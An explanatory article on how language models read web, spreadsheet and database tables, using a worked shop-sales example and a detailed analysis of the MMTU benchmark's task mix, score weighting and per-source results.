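# How language models handle web, spreadsheet and relational tables, and what table benchmarks show

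## Tables from web pages, spreadsheets and databases, and how models read them

A table arranges data in rows and columns, and a cell has meaning only together with its row and column heading. Large language models are programs that learn from vast amounts of text to continue a text piece by piece. People now routinely ask them to look up facts in tables, clean lists, write spreadsheet formulas and query company databases. Researchers measure how well models handle tables with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The tables in these benchmarks come mostly from web pages, spreadsheets and relational databases, and the input a model receives differs among the three.

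### The three sources

Web tables are usually small and often come from Wikipedia. Lehmberg, Ritze and colleagues (2016), in *A Large Public Corpus of Web Tables containing Time and Context Metadata*, searched 1.78 billion pages and found 233 million tables with real content. Nearly 98% of all the tables they found were used only for page layout. Among those that list things in rows and their attributes in columns, the median table has 6 rows and 4 columns. Header rows are common but informal. Much of the context is outside the table, in the page title and surrounding text. A table about a single person or product often omits the name of its subject, so it may be unclear what the table is about once it is copied out of its page.

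A spreadsheet table belongs to a workbook, a file that can hold several worksheets. Its cells may contain formulas as well as values, and its author lays it out for people to read. In *Large Language Model for Table Processing*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) list merged cells, stacked headings and annotations as features that help people but make tables hard for machines to parse. Most workbooks are small. In *Enron versus EUSES*, Jansen (2015) measured workbooks from the email archive of the bankrupt energy company Enron and found a median of 701 filled cells and one worksheet, although the largest held 889,952 cells. Only a fifth of the workbooks had a worksheet that referred to another.

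Recent benchmarks use larger workbooks. Garre, Mehta and Chen (2026), in *GDP.xlsx*, collected 70 requests that professionals wrote about complete files, which have a median of about 3,600 filled cells. The 321 business tasks in *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) average 11.8 worksheets each. In such files, a fill colour can mark a record as invalid, a comment can change how to read a figure, and a filter can hide a relevant row. Some context isn't recorded in the file because the people who use it every day already know it, such as which worksheet is out of date.

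A relational table has a schema, a list of named columns and data types that someone fixes before any data goes in. It is usually one of several tables in a database. Keys, columns whose values identify rows, let a query match a row in one table with rows in another. Databases vary widely in size. *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark BIRD, whose databases average 7.3 tables and 549,000 rows, against 5.1 tables and 2,000 rows in the older benchmark Spider. *Spider 2.0* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports 54 columns per database in BIRD and 744 in its own benchmark, which draws on industrial applications. A model reading relational tables mostly lacks the vocabulary, because column names are often abbreviations and values are often codes. In one BIRD database about basketball, for example, the position "center" appears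 as the letter C.

These categories overlap. Researchers on web tables call a table "relational" if its rows describe things and its columns describe attributes, even if it doesn't come from a database. Files of comma-separated values (CSV) fall in between. For *GitTables*, Hulsebos, Demiralp and Groth (2021) collected a million CSV files from the code-hosting site GitHub because they resemble database tables more than web tables do. These files average 142 rows and 12 columns. "ID", a usual heading for a key column, is not among the twenty most common headings in a large corpus of web tables.

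### One set of sales figures in three forms

Suppose that five shops report their March sales in thousands of euros, and that one figure is still provisional. The question is how much the northern shops sold, counting only final figures. On the company's web page the data might look like this:

| Shop | Region | March sales | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | North | 120 | final |
| Birch | South | 90 | final |
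| Cedar | North | 80 | final |
| Dogwood | North | 60 | provisional |
| Elm | South | 50 | final |

A reader picks out Alder and Cedar, skips Dogwood, and adds 120 and 80 to get 200. A model gives a direct answer when it does the same without running code.

The accounts department's workbook uses a yellow fill instead of the status column, and a note on a second worksheet explains that yellow means provisional. The workbook also has a total row.

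| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shop | Region | March |
| 2 | Alder | North | 120 |
| 3 | Birch | South | 90 |
| 4 | Cedar | North | 80 |
| 5 | Dogwood | North | 60 (yellow fill) |
| 6 | Elm | South | 50 |
| 7 | Total | | =SUM(C2:C6), displayed as 400 |

The obvious formula, `=SUMIF(B2:B6,"North",C2:C6)`, returns 260, because ordinary worksheet functions ignore fill colour. Someone who has seen the yellow cell and found the note can write `=SUMIF(B2:B6,"North",C2:C6)-C5` and get 200. A formula for company-wide sales that sums C2 to C7 gives 800, twice the true figure, because it includes the total row. Such double counting is one of the ten error types in the debugging tasks of *SpreadsheetBench 2*.

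The company database splits the same facts between two tables, `stores` and `march_sales`:

| store_id | name | region |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alder | North |
| 2 | Birch | South |
| 3 | Cedar | North |
| 4 | Dogwood | North |
| 5 | Elm | South |

| store_id | amt | st |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | F |
| 2 | 90 | F |
| 3 | 80 | F |
| 4 | 60 | P |
| 5 | 50 | F |

Neither table is enough, since one has the regions and the other the amounts. A query in SQL, the standard language of relational databases, joins them through `store_id`:

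```
SELECT SUM(m.amt)
FROM march_sales AS m
JOIN stores AS s ON m.store_id = s.store_id
WHERE s.region = 'North' AND m.st = 'F';
```

The database returns 200. Writing the query requires knowing that `st` holds the status and that F stands for final, and the tables do not include these definitions. The model does not need to add anything up or read any rows of sales. Text-to-SQL is the task of turning an ordinary question into such a query.

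### How a table reaches a model

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so a table must first be converted into a sequence of text, a step called serialization. Markdown, the most common format according to *Toward Real-World Table Agents* (2025), puts each row on its own line with vertical bars between the cells, as in `| Alder | North | 120 | final |`. CSV separates cells with commas, JSON pairs every value with its column name, and HTML wraps every cell in tags.

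Writing a table out as text, row by row, separates cells that are neighbours in a column. Alder's 120 and Birch's 90 are four cells apart in the text of the web version, and would be twelve apart in a table with twelve columns. Li, He and colleagues (2023) showed in *Table-GPT* that this could matter a great deal for an early model. They emptied one cell in each of 1,000 real tables and asked GPT-3.5 where the gap was. With the bars still in place and no worked examples in the prompt, the model named the right row 87% of the time but the right column only 30% of the time.

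The cost in tokens depends on the number of cells. If a cell takes about two tokens and its separator one, a table with *n* rows, a header and *k* columns needs roughly

$$T \approx 3k(n+1)$$

tokens. A web table of 14 rows and 5 columns comes to 225. The average GitHub table in the collection of Hulsebos and colleagues, with 142 rows and 12 columns, comes to about 5,100. An average BIRD database, if one assumes seven columns to a row, comes to some 11.5 million. Doubling both the rows and the columns roughly quadruples the bill.

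The number of tokens a table takes also depends on its format. JSON repeats each column name in every row, as *JTON* (2026) points out, so the five-row web table above would contain 20 column names instead of four. HTML preserves headings that span several columns, which Markdown flattens, but it takes more tokens. Markdown used 42% fewer tokens than HTML in *TeleTables* (2026), a benchmark of telecom tables, but only 8 to 17% fewer in *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026), where the tables are part of long documents and ordinary prose probably makes up much of the input. Whether the format also affects accuracy has changed between older and newer models.

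Wu, Ritter and Xu (2025), in *Tabular Data Understanding with LLMs*, note that when a table is too long for the model's input, developers often truncate it or pass on only a sample, so rows can be lost. They also describe giving the model only the schema, for example as the `CREATE TABLE` statements that set up the database. A schema gets longer with more columns but not with more rows. However, it leaves out the values. In the shop database, the schema would show that `st` is a text column, but not whether to search it for `F`, `final` or `Final`. Some developers add a few sample rows for this reason, and BIRD supplies description files that explain abbreviations and codes. This approach is little help with an irregular worksheet, because the worksheet may not have a schema.

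In the most recent benchmarks, the model often works as an agent, using tools over many steps. Garre and colleagues give it a terminal, Python libraries for spreadsheets and up to an hour with the file. It can list the worksheets, print a range of cells, look up their fill colours and compute a sum in code. Lei and colleagues' agents query a live database, check the results and revise their queries. Table size then matters less for the prompt, but the agent has to decide where to look. An agent that loads only the cell values of the shop workbook will get 260 and see no sign that anything is wrong.

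(Models can also take a table as an image, which keeps the layout and becomes hard to read as the table grows, or through a special encoder for rows and columns.)

### How benchmarks score an answer

The simplest way to score direct answers is exact match, which requires the reply to equal the reference answer. It is easy to run but can reject correct replies. If the reference is "200" and the table is in thousands of euros, a reply of "200,000 euros" fails unless the scoring program normalizes units. Some benchmarks relax the comparison, for instance by ignoring the order of a list.

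Code needs another rule, since many different queries are equally good. Execution accuracy compares what the queries return. Li and colleagues define it for BIRD as the share of questions on which the model's query and the reference query give identical results:

$$\mathrm{EX} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(V_n,\hat V_n)$$

Here $V_n$ is the result of the reference query for question *n*, $\hat V_n$ is the result of the model's query, and the indicator is 1 if the two results agree and 0 otherwise. According to *ReToolSQL* (2026), the scoring program converts both results to unordered sets of distinct rows, so row order and repeated rows do not affect the score.

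The rule can pass a wrong query that returns the right number by luck. If Dogwood were a southern shop, for example, a query that did not exclude provisional figures would still return 200 and pass. The rule can also fail a reasonable query when the question allows more than one reading. *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026) reports that each Spider 2.0 task originally had one reference query, and that the maintainers later found many tasks with several valid queries and different correct results. Lei and colleagues had anticipated a milder form of this problem, and their scoring ignores extra columns that the question did not rule out.

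Open-ended work on a workbook has no single reference answer, so experts write a list of criteria and a judge, usually another model, marks each one as met or not. For the shop question, the criteria might be that the reply gives 200, leaves out Dogwood, and explains why. Garre and colleagues use about 11 criteria per task and rank models by strict pass@1, the share of single attempts that meet all of them. This is severe, because a model that met each of 11 criteria 90% of the time, independently, would pass only 31% of its attempts. The same effect appears in the financial modelling tasks of *SpreadsheetBench 2*, where Claude Opus 4.6 got 90% of the target cells right but only 34% of its finished workbooks matched the reference in every cell.

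### Why a gap between sources does not identify its cause

Benchmarks that take their tables from different sources almost always differ in other ways too. If models score lower on a database benchmark than on one built from Wikipedia tables, the source of the tables may not be the reason.

| Factor | Web table | Spreadsheet table | Relational table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Often a few dozen cells | Hundreds to many thousands of cells | Up to hundreds of thousands of rows or more |
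| Usual task | Find or check a fact | Complete, repair or explain a workbook | Query the data |
| Layout | Mostly a plain grid | Merged cells, total rows, colours | Fixed, named columns |
| Number of tables | Usually one | One or several worksheets | Several, with keys |
| Form of answer | Direct answer | Formula, edited file or written reply | SQL |
| Chance that the model saw it in training | High for Wikipedia | Varies with the file | Low for private data, higher for public databases |

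Any of these rows could produce a gap on its own, and the scoring rule tends to change with the form of the answer. The field pairs sources with tasks almost by convention. Lu and colleagues list question answering and fact checking under web tables, manipulation under spreadsheets, and text-to-SQL under databases. *Tursio Database Search* (2026) similarly separates questions whose answer is in one table from business questions that need joins across many. Size also varies with the task, even within a single benchmark. In *MMTU* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2025), a very broad collection, questions about matching two records take at most 425 tokens, while those about finding one cell in a large table take more than 11,000.

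Tables of all these kinds can lack context, which the wording of a question can supply. Gomm, de Rijke and Hulsebos (2026), in *Open Tabular Insight Extraction*, found that benchmark questions routinely mention columns, files and values that a person new to the data could not know. "Sum `amt` where `st` is F" is a much easier request than the one about northern shops, even on the same database.

Prior exposure is the hardest factor to see from outside. *Elephants Never Forget* (Bordt, 2024) reports that language models had memorized many popular public datasets word for word, and that they did better on data from before their training ended than on data released afterwards. A model can also benefit from exposure without being able to recite the data, so *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues, 2025) separates memorization, the ability to reproduce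 training data, from contamination, where earlier exposure spoils a test as a measure of skill on new data. Models had to choose among five ways to fill hidden cells in a real row, or pick the one genuine row out of five. Across seven models, the study found clear evidence of contamination in four of eight well-known public datasets. Its threshold is low, since a model only has to beat random guessing by a statistically significant margin, and knowing which values are typical can help with that. Still, the bias clearly favours tables that have been public for years, which describes most Wikipedia tables and very few company databases.

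## What the MMTU benchmark contains

MMTU (Massive Multi-Task Table Understanding and Reasoning) contains web, spreadsheet and relational tables. Researchers at Microsoft and the University of Michigan built it, and Xing and colleagues presented it at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. Whether it allows a fair comparison of the three kinds of table depends on how the team matched tables to tasks when assembling it.

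### How the team chose the questions

Most of the questions come from earlier research. Xing and colleagues searched two decades of papers from conferences on data management, programming languages and the web for table tasks that other researchers had defined and supplied with correct answers. They used AI research tools and keyword searches of titles. Only 6 of the 25 tasks they chose were already common in tests of language models. The other 19 are mostly jobs for data engineers and database administrators, such as deciding whether two records describe the same product.

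A task had to meet three conditions to be included in MMTU. It had to be something users need that would otherwise take an expert, which ruled out internal database problems such as finding the fastest way to run a query. It needed a single correct answer, labelled by hand. Its tables had to be real, not generated or altered for an experiment. This left 25 tasks and 52 datasets. The search also relied on the team's own experience in the field, and several tasks, including formula prediction and error detection, use data from studies co-written by Yeye He, the paper's second author.

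The team then put every question into the same form, with an instruction, one or more tables and a correct answer. They took at most 1,000 questions from any dataset and used GPT-4o to screen out anything that raised privacy or security concerns. None of the questions is multiple choice. When the answer is SQL or Python code, the scoring program runs it and checks the output. For other tasks, the program can compare a structured answer, such as a list whose order doesn't matter, with the correct one.

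Experts checked the data, instruction, correct answer and scoring program for 20 questions from each task, or 500 questions in all, less than 2% of the total. This should catch a fault that affects a whole task, but it can easily miss scattered mistakes. If 5% of a task's answers were wrong, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about 36% of the time.

A second round of cleaning reduced the benchmark from 30,647 questions to 28,136 in the official release of October 2025, which Xing and colleagues call MMTU 1.0. The team removed about 8% of the questions after o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, flagged them. The number of SQL questions fell by 24%, from 3,289 to 2,489, and the share of relational tables fell from 21.6% to 17.7%. Filtering with o4-mini gave at most a small advantage to that model, which is also one of those tested. Its overall score rose by 2.1 percentage points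 between the two versions, compared with 1.6 for GPT-4o.

### The tasks

The 25 tasks fall into ten categories. The counts below are for the first version.

| Category | What a model must do | Tasks | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table matching | Match records, match columns, or match headings to values | 3 | 6,055 | 19.8% |
| Data cleaning | Fill in missing values, find errors, or split a list into columns | 3 | 4,987 | 16.3% |
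| Column transformation | Predict a formula, or derive a new column from examples | 3 | 4,325 | 14.1% |
| Table question answering | Answer a question or check a statement without running code | 2 | 3,424 | 11.2% |
| Text-to-SQL | Turn a question into a query | 1 | 3,289 | 10.7% |
| Knowledge-base mapping | Link cells, columns or pairs of columns to a catalogue of known things | 3 | 3,000 | 9.8% |
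| Table understanding | Find the value at a given position, or the position of a given value | 2 | 2,000 | 6.5% |
| Column relationships | Find columns that depend on one another | 3 | 1,894 | 6.2% |
| Table transformation | Write a program that changes a table's shape or contents | 3 | 1,025 | 3.3% |
| Table joins | Work out how tables link together | 2 | 648 | 2.1% |

Four of the tasks give an idea of the range.

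In formula prediction, a model sees part of a worksheet and must supply the formula for one cell. In the shop workbook, the cell might be C7, next to the label "Total" and below five sales figures, and the correct answer would be `=SUM(C2:C6)`. The model has to infer the intended calculation from the labels and neighbouring cells. The questions come from four collections of workbooks, including ones from Enron and the network equipment maker Cisco. Xing and colleagues mention running the answers only for SQL and Python, so a formula that gives the right number but is written differently, such as `=C2+C3+C4+C5+C6`, may count as wrong.

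Join detection uses a group of related tables. The model must list every pair of columns that links two of them. Suppose that the shop database had a third table, `staff`, with the columns `id`, `name` and `store_id`. The correct answer would link both `march_sales` and `staff` to `stores` through `store_id`. If there were five employees, numbered 1 to 5, the column `staff.id` would also match the shop numbers perfectly, and a careless model might add it as a third link. Scores on this task are F1 scores, which combine precision *P*, the share of the model's links that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of the correct links that the model found:

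$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If a model finds both correct links and adds a false one, *P* is 2/3, *R* is 1 and the score is 0.8. The model does not have to write a query, so the task is not a coding question even though the tables are relational.

In the error detection task, the model must find values that do not fit the rest of their column. In a region column that reads North, South, North, Nroth, South, for example, it should report "Nroth". It must not report values that are rare but correct. The task has two datasets, one of relational tables and one of spreadsheets, each with about 1,000 questions in the first version. No other MMTU task has datasets named after the source of their tables, so this task comes closest to comparing two sources on the same work.

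Table reshaping starts from a table that people can read easily but a database cannot use. Xing and colleagues give the example of a table of baseball teams in the World Series, which includes these rows:

| Series appearances | Team | Wins | Losses | Win % | Season(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Toronto Blue Jays | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1992, 1993 |
| 2 | Miami Marlins | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1997, 2003 |

The last column has several years in each cell, which makes it hard to search or count by year. An operation called "explode" fixes this by giving each year its own row, which turns these two rows into four. The model has to name both the operation and the column, counting columns from zero, so the correct answer is "explode" on column 5. In the example, the model chose the right operation but gave the column as 4, so the whole answer was wrong.

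### Shares of tables and shares of questions

The current release has 61,763 tables, of which 74.9% are web tables, 17.7% are relational tables and 7.4% are spreadsheet tables. These shares differ from the shares of questions about each source because some questions come with many more tables than others. Most questions (71.3%) come with one table, while 18.8% come with two and 10.0% come with three or more.

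If a table is counted each time a question uses it, about half of the tables in MMTU belong to the tenth of the questions that have three or more tables. These questions have about 31,100 tables in total, or about 11 each, and the questions with one or two tables have about 30,600. Most of the questions with three or more tables are probably SQL questions, because join detection had only 517 questions in the first version and few other tasks involve groups of tables. If so, relational tables account for a larger share of the tables than of the questions.

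Spreadsheets in MMTU hardly appear outside two tasks, formula prediction and error detection. The first version had 4,716 spreadsheet tables. Formula prediction had 3,626 questions and the spreadsheet half of error detection had about 1,000, so assuming one table per question, these questions account for about 98% of the spreadsheet tables. They made up 15% of all questions, although spreadsheets were only 6.9% of all tables. Most of the spreadsheet questions test formula prediction, so a low score on them would mostly reflect poor performance on that task.

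Coding questions make up 26.1% of the current release. SQL accounts for 8.8% (2,489 of 28,136 questions), though the paper gives 18.8%, which must be a misprint. Python and spreadsheet formulas together make up the other 17.3%. In the first version, Python had 1,593 questions (5.2%) and formulas had 3,626 (11.8%). Formula questions use tables from spreadsheets, and SQL questions mostly use tables from databases. One exception is WikiSQL, one of the five text-to-SQL datasets, which uses tables from Wikipedia.

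### Large tables and short questions

The average table in MMTU has 2,659 rows and 33,251 cells. At about three tokens per cell, writing it out would take roughly 100,000 tokens. Very few questions are anywhere near that long. Xing and colleagues report the length of the questions in each task, measured in GPT-4o's tokens:

| Task | Shortest | Median | Three-quarters are below | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
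| Matching two records | 175 | 232 | 249 | 425 |
| Error detection | 211 | 293 | 639 | 21,040 |
| Table question answering | 229 | 537 | 847 | 13,752 |
| Text-to-SQL | 418 | 1,245 | 3,293 | 35,250 |
| Formula prediction | 269 | 1,315 | 1,564 | 10,332 |
| Table reshaping | 534 | 1,692 | 3,621 | 76,096 |
| Join detection | 477 | 3,972 | 6,741 | 107,690 |
| Finding one cell in a large table | 11,123 | 22,737 | 23,664 | 72,009 |

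In 17 of the 25 tasks, the median question is under 2,000 tokens, and in 10 it is under 1,000. A few very large tables must be pulling up the average length. Some of their rows probably never reach the model, since the text-to-SQL datasets include BIRD, which has very large databases, yet no text-to-SQL question is longer than 35,250 tokens.

Differences in table size between the sources can shrink or disappear in the prompt. The median spreadsheet formula question is almost exactly as long as the median database SQL question. The two table understanding tasks are long by design, using 100 real tables with at least 50 rows and 50 columns.

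### What the overall score gives weight to

A benchmark with such uneven tasks can produce quite different totals depending on how it averages them. The published results reveal the method. MMTU-Benchmark's *MMTU leaderboard* lists an overall score for each model and a score for each of the ten categories. If one multiplies each category's score by its number of tasks, adds up the results and divides by 25, the answer for GPT-5 is 0.696, exactly its overall score. A plain average of the ten categories would give 0.713. The same calculation works for other leading models, so the overall score *S* is the average of the 25 task scores $s_t$:

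$$S = \frac{1}{25}\sum_{t=1}^{25} s_t$$

Each task therefore counts for 4% of the total score, however many questions it has. In the first version, the record-matching task had 4,380 questions and one of the table transformation tasks had 87, so a single question in the smaller task affected the total about 50 times as much as one in the larger.

Some data also counts twice, because two tasks come from the same datasets. One is to complete a column by meaning, such as giving the capital of each country. The other is to join two tables by meaning, such as a list of countries and a list of capitals. Each task has 131 questions, and together they make up 8% of the overall score. Text-to-SQL, with 3,289 questions in the first version, makes up 4%.

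The effect on the three sources can only be estimated, because the published figures do not assign each question to a source. Spreadsheets are the easiest to estimate. Formula prediction contributes 4% of the overall score. Xing and colleagues weight a task's datasets equally in their detailed results, so the spreadsheet half of error detection adds another 2%. Spreadsheets thus account for about 6% of the overall score, compared with 15% of the questions in the first version. For relational tables, text-to-SQL and join detection together contribute 8%, and other tasks add smaller amounts that are hard to separate. Web tables probably account for most of the rest, though some datasets, such as pairs of product records from online shops, do not fit neatly into any of the three categories.

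The total MMTU score is a reasonable summary of how well a model does across many table tasks. It is a very poor measure of how well a model handles spreadsheets or databases in particular, because two models with the same total could differ a great deal on either.

### What the benchmark leaves out

MMTU omits some common tasks because every question needs a single correct answer. People can reasonably disagree about the best way to summarize a table, generate one or add useful new information to one. Xing and colleagues list this omission as a main limitation. They also acknowledge that a survey of published research misses work that matters in practice but that few researchers have studied or labelled. Their example is multi-turn work, in which a user asks for one change to a table, looks at the result and then asks for another.

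Models also receive the tables only as text, though the team names image input as future work. Spreadsheets lose more than the other sources do, because text formats such as Markdown and CSV can't store cell comments or fill colours like the yellow in the shop workbook. Xing and colleagues chose not to depend on particular file types so that the benchmark could be larger and apply to spreadsheets, databases and programming notebooks. But this makes a spreadsheet in MMTU look more like a web table than it does in Excel.

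In the standard procedure, one script collects the model's replies to all the questions, and a second script then runs any code in them and scores the results. The model therefore cannot test and revise its code as an agent can.

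## MMTU scores by table source, answer type and cause of error

OpenAI's GPT-5 has the highest published MMTU score, 0.696 on a scale from 0 to 1, followed by its o3 at 0.691. Both are reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 0.579, and GPT-5-Chat, a chat model that answers immediately, scored 0.577. Xing and colleagues give each score a margin of 0.01 either way, so the first two models are practically tied, and so are the last two.

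Every result on the MMTU-Benchmark leaderboard is dated 20 October 2025, and no newer model had been added by July 2026. Models have improved a great deal since October 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do. They are more useful for comparing tasks, because every model answered the same questions.

### Scores by category

The leaderboard gives these scores for the ten categories:

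| Category | GPT-5 | o3 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table understanding | 0.929 | 0.883 | 0.538 | 0.591 |
| Table matching | 0.916 | 0.911 | 0.860 | 0.874 |
| Table question answering | 0.895 | 0.851 | 0.857 | 0.728 |
| Table joins | 0.760 | 0.765 | 0.767 | 0.759 |
| Text-to-SQL | 0.711 | 0.710 | 0.681 | 0.704 |
| Column relationships | 0.648 | 0.687 | 0.581 | 0.452 |
| Table transformation | 0.631 | 0.608 | 0.383 | 0.445 |
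| Knowledge-base mapping | 0.612 | 0.614 | 0.490 | 0.543 |
| Column transformation | 0.521 | 0.520 | 0.451 | 0.416 |
| Data cleaning | 0.511 | 0.518 | 0.399 | 0.456 |

Some of the high scores are partly due to the question format. Table matching includes deciding whether two records describe the same thing, and table question answering includes deciding whether a table supports a statement. These questions have only two possible answers, so a model can often guess correctly. Guessing rarely works in most of the data cleaning tasks, where a model has to supply a missing value or find incorrect ones.

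GPT-5 scores 0.119 higher than GPT-5-Chat overall, but the gap varies widely by task. The two table understanding tasks, in which a model looks up cells in large tables, account for 23% of the gap but make up only 8% of the total score. Text-to-SQL and table joins account for almost none of the gap.

### Two scores for the same task

An appendix to the paper lists scores for individual datasets, and some differ sharply from those on the leaderboard. For example, GPT-5 scores 0.711 on text-to-SQL on the leaderboard but 0.574 in the appendix. Text-to-SQL is the only task in its category, so averaging with other tasks cannot explain the difference.

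Dataset weighting alone also cannot explain the difference between the two lists, as o4-mini's results on table question answering show. Its leaderboard score in this category is 0.887. In the first version of the paper, Xing and colleagues gave it 0.943 for checking statements and 0.819 on the easiest of the three question-answering datasets. Even if that dataset were the only one of the three that counted, the category average would be only 0.881. The two lists must therefore be based on different questions or different scoring.

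The most likely reason is the clean-up before the official release. It removed about a quarter of the SQL questions, far above the average, and 26% of the table question-answering questions, reducing them from 2,424 to 1,793. Between the first version and the leaderboard, o4-mini's scores also rose in both areas, by 0.101 on text-to-SQL and 0.102 on table question answering. Its scores in table understanding, table transformation, column transformation and data cleaning changed by less than 0.002.

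GPT-5's appendix scores fit the same explanation. The model scores 0.635 on question answering, so even a perfect score on checking statements would bring the category score to only 0.818, well below the leaderboard's 0.895. The appendix probably still covers the original questions, while the leaderboard covers only those that remained.

The leaderboard scores are more accurate than the appendix scores if the clean-up removed only faulty questions, but they overstate the models' ability if it also removed questions that were merely difficult. Either way, a leaderboard score for one task should not be compared with an appendix score for another.

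### Comparing the three sources

Xing and colleagues do not publish scores by table source. However, the name of a dataset often reveals where its tables come from, so the appendix allows a partial reconstruction. For GPT-5, three results stand out:

| Source of the tables | Task | What the model receives | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company spreadsheets | Formula prediction | Part of a worksheet and the position of an empty cell | 0.170 |
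| Databases, and Wikipedia in one dataset of five | Text-to-SQL | A question and one or more tables | 0.574 |
| Wikipedia | Table question answering | A question and one table | 0.827 |

The task changes along with the source in every row, so the scores don't by themselves show that GPT-5 was good with web tables, mediocre with databases and very poor with spreadsheets. In the shop example, the Wikipedia task is like asking for the northern shops' final sales and accepting 200 as the answer. The database task involves the same question, but the model must work out which columns and codes matter and write a correct query at the first attempt. The spreadsheet task includes no question, so the model has to infer what the spreadsheet's author wanted to calculate.

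#### Why formula prediction scores are so low

The formula questions come from *Auto-Formula* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024), which used workbooks from Enron, Cisco, the energy company PGE and the chip maker Texas Instruments. In one example, cells C7 to C37 list colours, C41 contains the word "Brown", and the cell to its right is empty. The spreadsheet author's formula for that cell was `=COUNTIF(C7:C37,C41)`, which counts how often "Brown" appears in the list. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that even a person might not guess this from the surrounding text. A total would be easier to guess, but more than 43% of the formulas in their workbooks use several functions.

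Their own system relies on something MMTU does not supply. Companies tend to reuse their worksheets, for example with one copy for each month or region, so the system searches the company's other files for a similar sheet and adapts the formula it finds there. MMTU's dataset names match the random sample of formulas on which Chen and colleagues tested it. The results for that system and for o4-mini, which saw only the worksheet in question, are very different:

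| Company | Share of formulas reproduced with similar sheets | o4-mini's score with one sheet |
|---|---|---|
| PGE | 0.93 | 0.113 |
| Enron | 0.62 | 0.122 |
| Texas Instruments | 0.45 | 0.154 |
| Cisco | 0.42 | 0.175 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.141 |

The order of the four companies is exactly reversed. PGE's formulas were the easiest to find in other files and the hardest for o4-mini to work out from a single file. Random sampling helps the search, because a later copy of a file may be available. When Chen and colleagues allowed only older files, the average fell to 0.54, still almost four times o4-mini's score. Much of the difficulty in this task therefore comes from missing information about what the author intended. The scores are therefore weak evidence of whether a model can write a formula when someone tells it what to calculate.

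Strict scoring may lower the results further. Chen and colleagues accept a prediction only if its functions and every cell reference match the spreadsheet author's formula. In the colour example, `=COUNTIF(C7:C37,"Brown")` returns the same number as the author's formula but would count as wrong. Xing and colleagues call their measure just "accuracy". If they kept the original rule, GPT-5's score of 0.170 excludes correct formulas written differently from the spreadsheet author's.

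#### Web and database tables in the same task

Text-to-SQL allows a better comparison of sources, because the model writes SQL both for the Wikipedia tables in WikiSQL and for the databases in the other four datasets. The first version of the paper gives these scores:

| Dataset | Source of the tables | GPT-4o | o4-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiSQL | Wikipedia | 0.745 | 0.734 | 0.720 |
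| Spider | Databases | 0.732 | 0.774 | 0.756 |
| KaggleDBQA | Databases | 0.292 | 0.508 | 0.503 |
| BIRD | Databases | 0.405 | 0.478 | 0.456 |
| Archer | Databases | 0.212 | 0.442 | 0.375 |

Two of these three models did slightly better on Spider's databases than on Wikipedia tables, as did Meta's chat model Llama 3.3 70B (0.766 against 0.663). Scores differ more between database collections. o4-mini's scores differ by 0.332 between Spider and Archer, but by only 0.040 between Spider and WikiSQL. Archer's questions require arithmetic, common sense and reasoning about hypothetical cases, and BIRD has far larger databases than Spider. The particular database and the kind of question are much better guides to the likely score than whether a table comes from a database.

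Scores vary similarly when the model reads a table and answers directly. On FinQA, which asks for calculations from financial reports, o4-mini scored 0.488, compared with 0.819 on Wikipedia tables. FinQA's tables come from a different kind of document, but its questions also need several steps of arithmetic, and the scores don't show how much each difference contributes to the gap.

### Error detection in spreadsheets and databases

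The error detection task uses the same instructions and scoring for its relational tables and its spreadsheets. These are the F1 scores from the first version:

| Model | Relational tables | Spreadsheet tables | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.266 | 0.188 | 0.078 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.176 | 0.152 | 0.024 |
| o4-mini | 0.168 | 0.120 | 0.048 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.140 | 0.078 | 0.062 |

All four models did worse on spreadsheets, by 28% on average. Each source had about 1,000 questions, so chance could explain Llama's small difference but probably not the other three. But all the scores are very low. A model that found half of the errors and raised four or five false alarms for each one would score about as well as GPT-4o did on relational tables.

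Layout probably does not explain the gap, since most of the questions are short and all the tables are plain text. The two datasets differ mainly in the values in their columns and the errors among them. Spreadsheets may contain more in-house codes and abbreviations, which look like errors to an outsider. Their errors may also be subtler or fewer, and if there are fewer, each false alarm would lower the F1 score more. Xing and colleagues did not match the two datasets on any of these points.

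Scores were slightly higher on relational tables, but the choice of model made more difference. GPT-4o did better on spreadsheets than either reasoning model did on relational tables.

### Code and direct answers

The appendix also makes it possible to compare questions that require code with questions that do not. At first sight, reasoning seems to help models read tables much more than it helps them query databases:

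| Task | Form of answer | GPT-5-Chat | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-SQL | SQL | 0.571 | 0.574 | 0.477 | 0.587 |
| Formula prediction | Formula | 0.081 | 0.170 | 0.042 | 0.141 |
| Table question answering | Direct answer | 0.460 | 0.635 | 0.429 | 0.627 |

From GPT-5-Chat to GPT-5, the SQL score rises by only 0.003, while the score for table questions rises by 0.175. Other tasks that require code improve much more than SQL. The score for formulas more than doubles, and the leaderboard score for the three table transformation tasks, which require Python, rises from 0.445 to 0.631. Between the older models, GPT-4o and o4-mini, the average score rises more on the six tasks that require code (from 0.327 to 0.528) than on the other 19 (from 0.543 to 0.674).

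Comparing a chat model with a reasoning model is an imprecise way to measure the effect of reasoning, since the two may also differ in size and training. MMTU-Benchmark allows a more precise comparison because it lists two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B's text-to-SQL score rises from 0.467 to 0.615, and the smaller Qwen3-8B's rises from 0.440 to 0.604.

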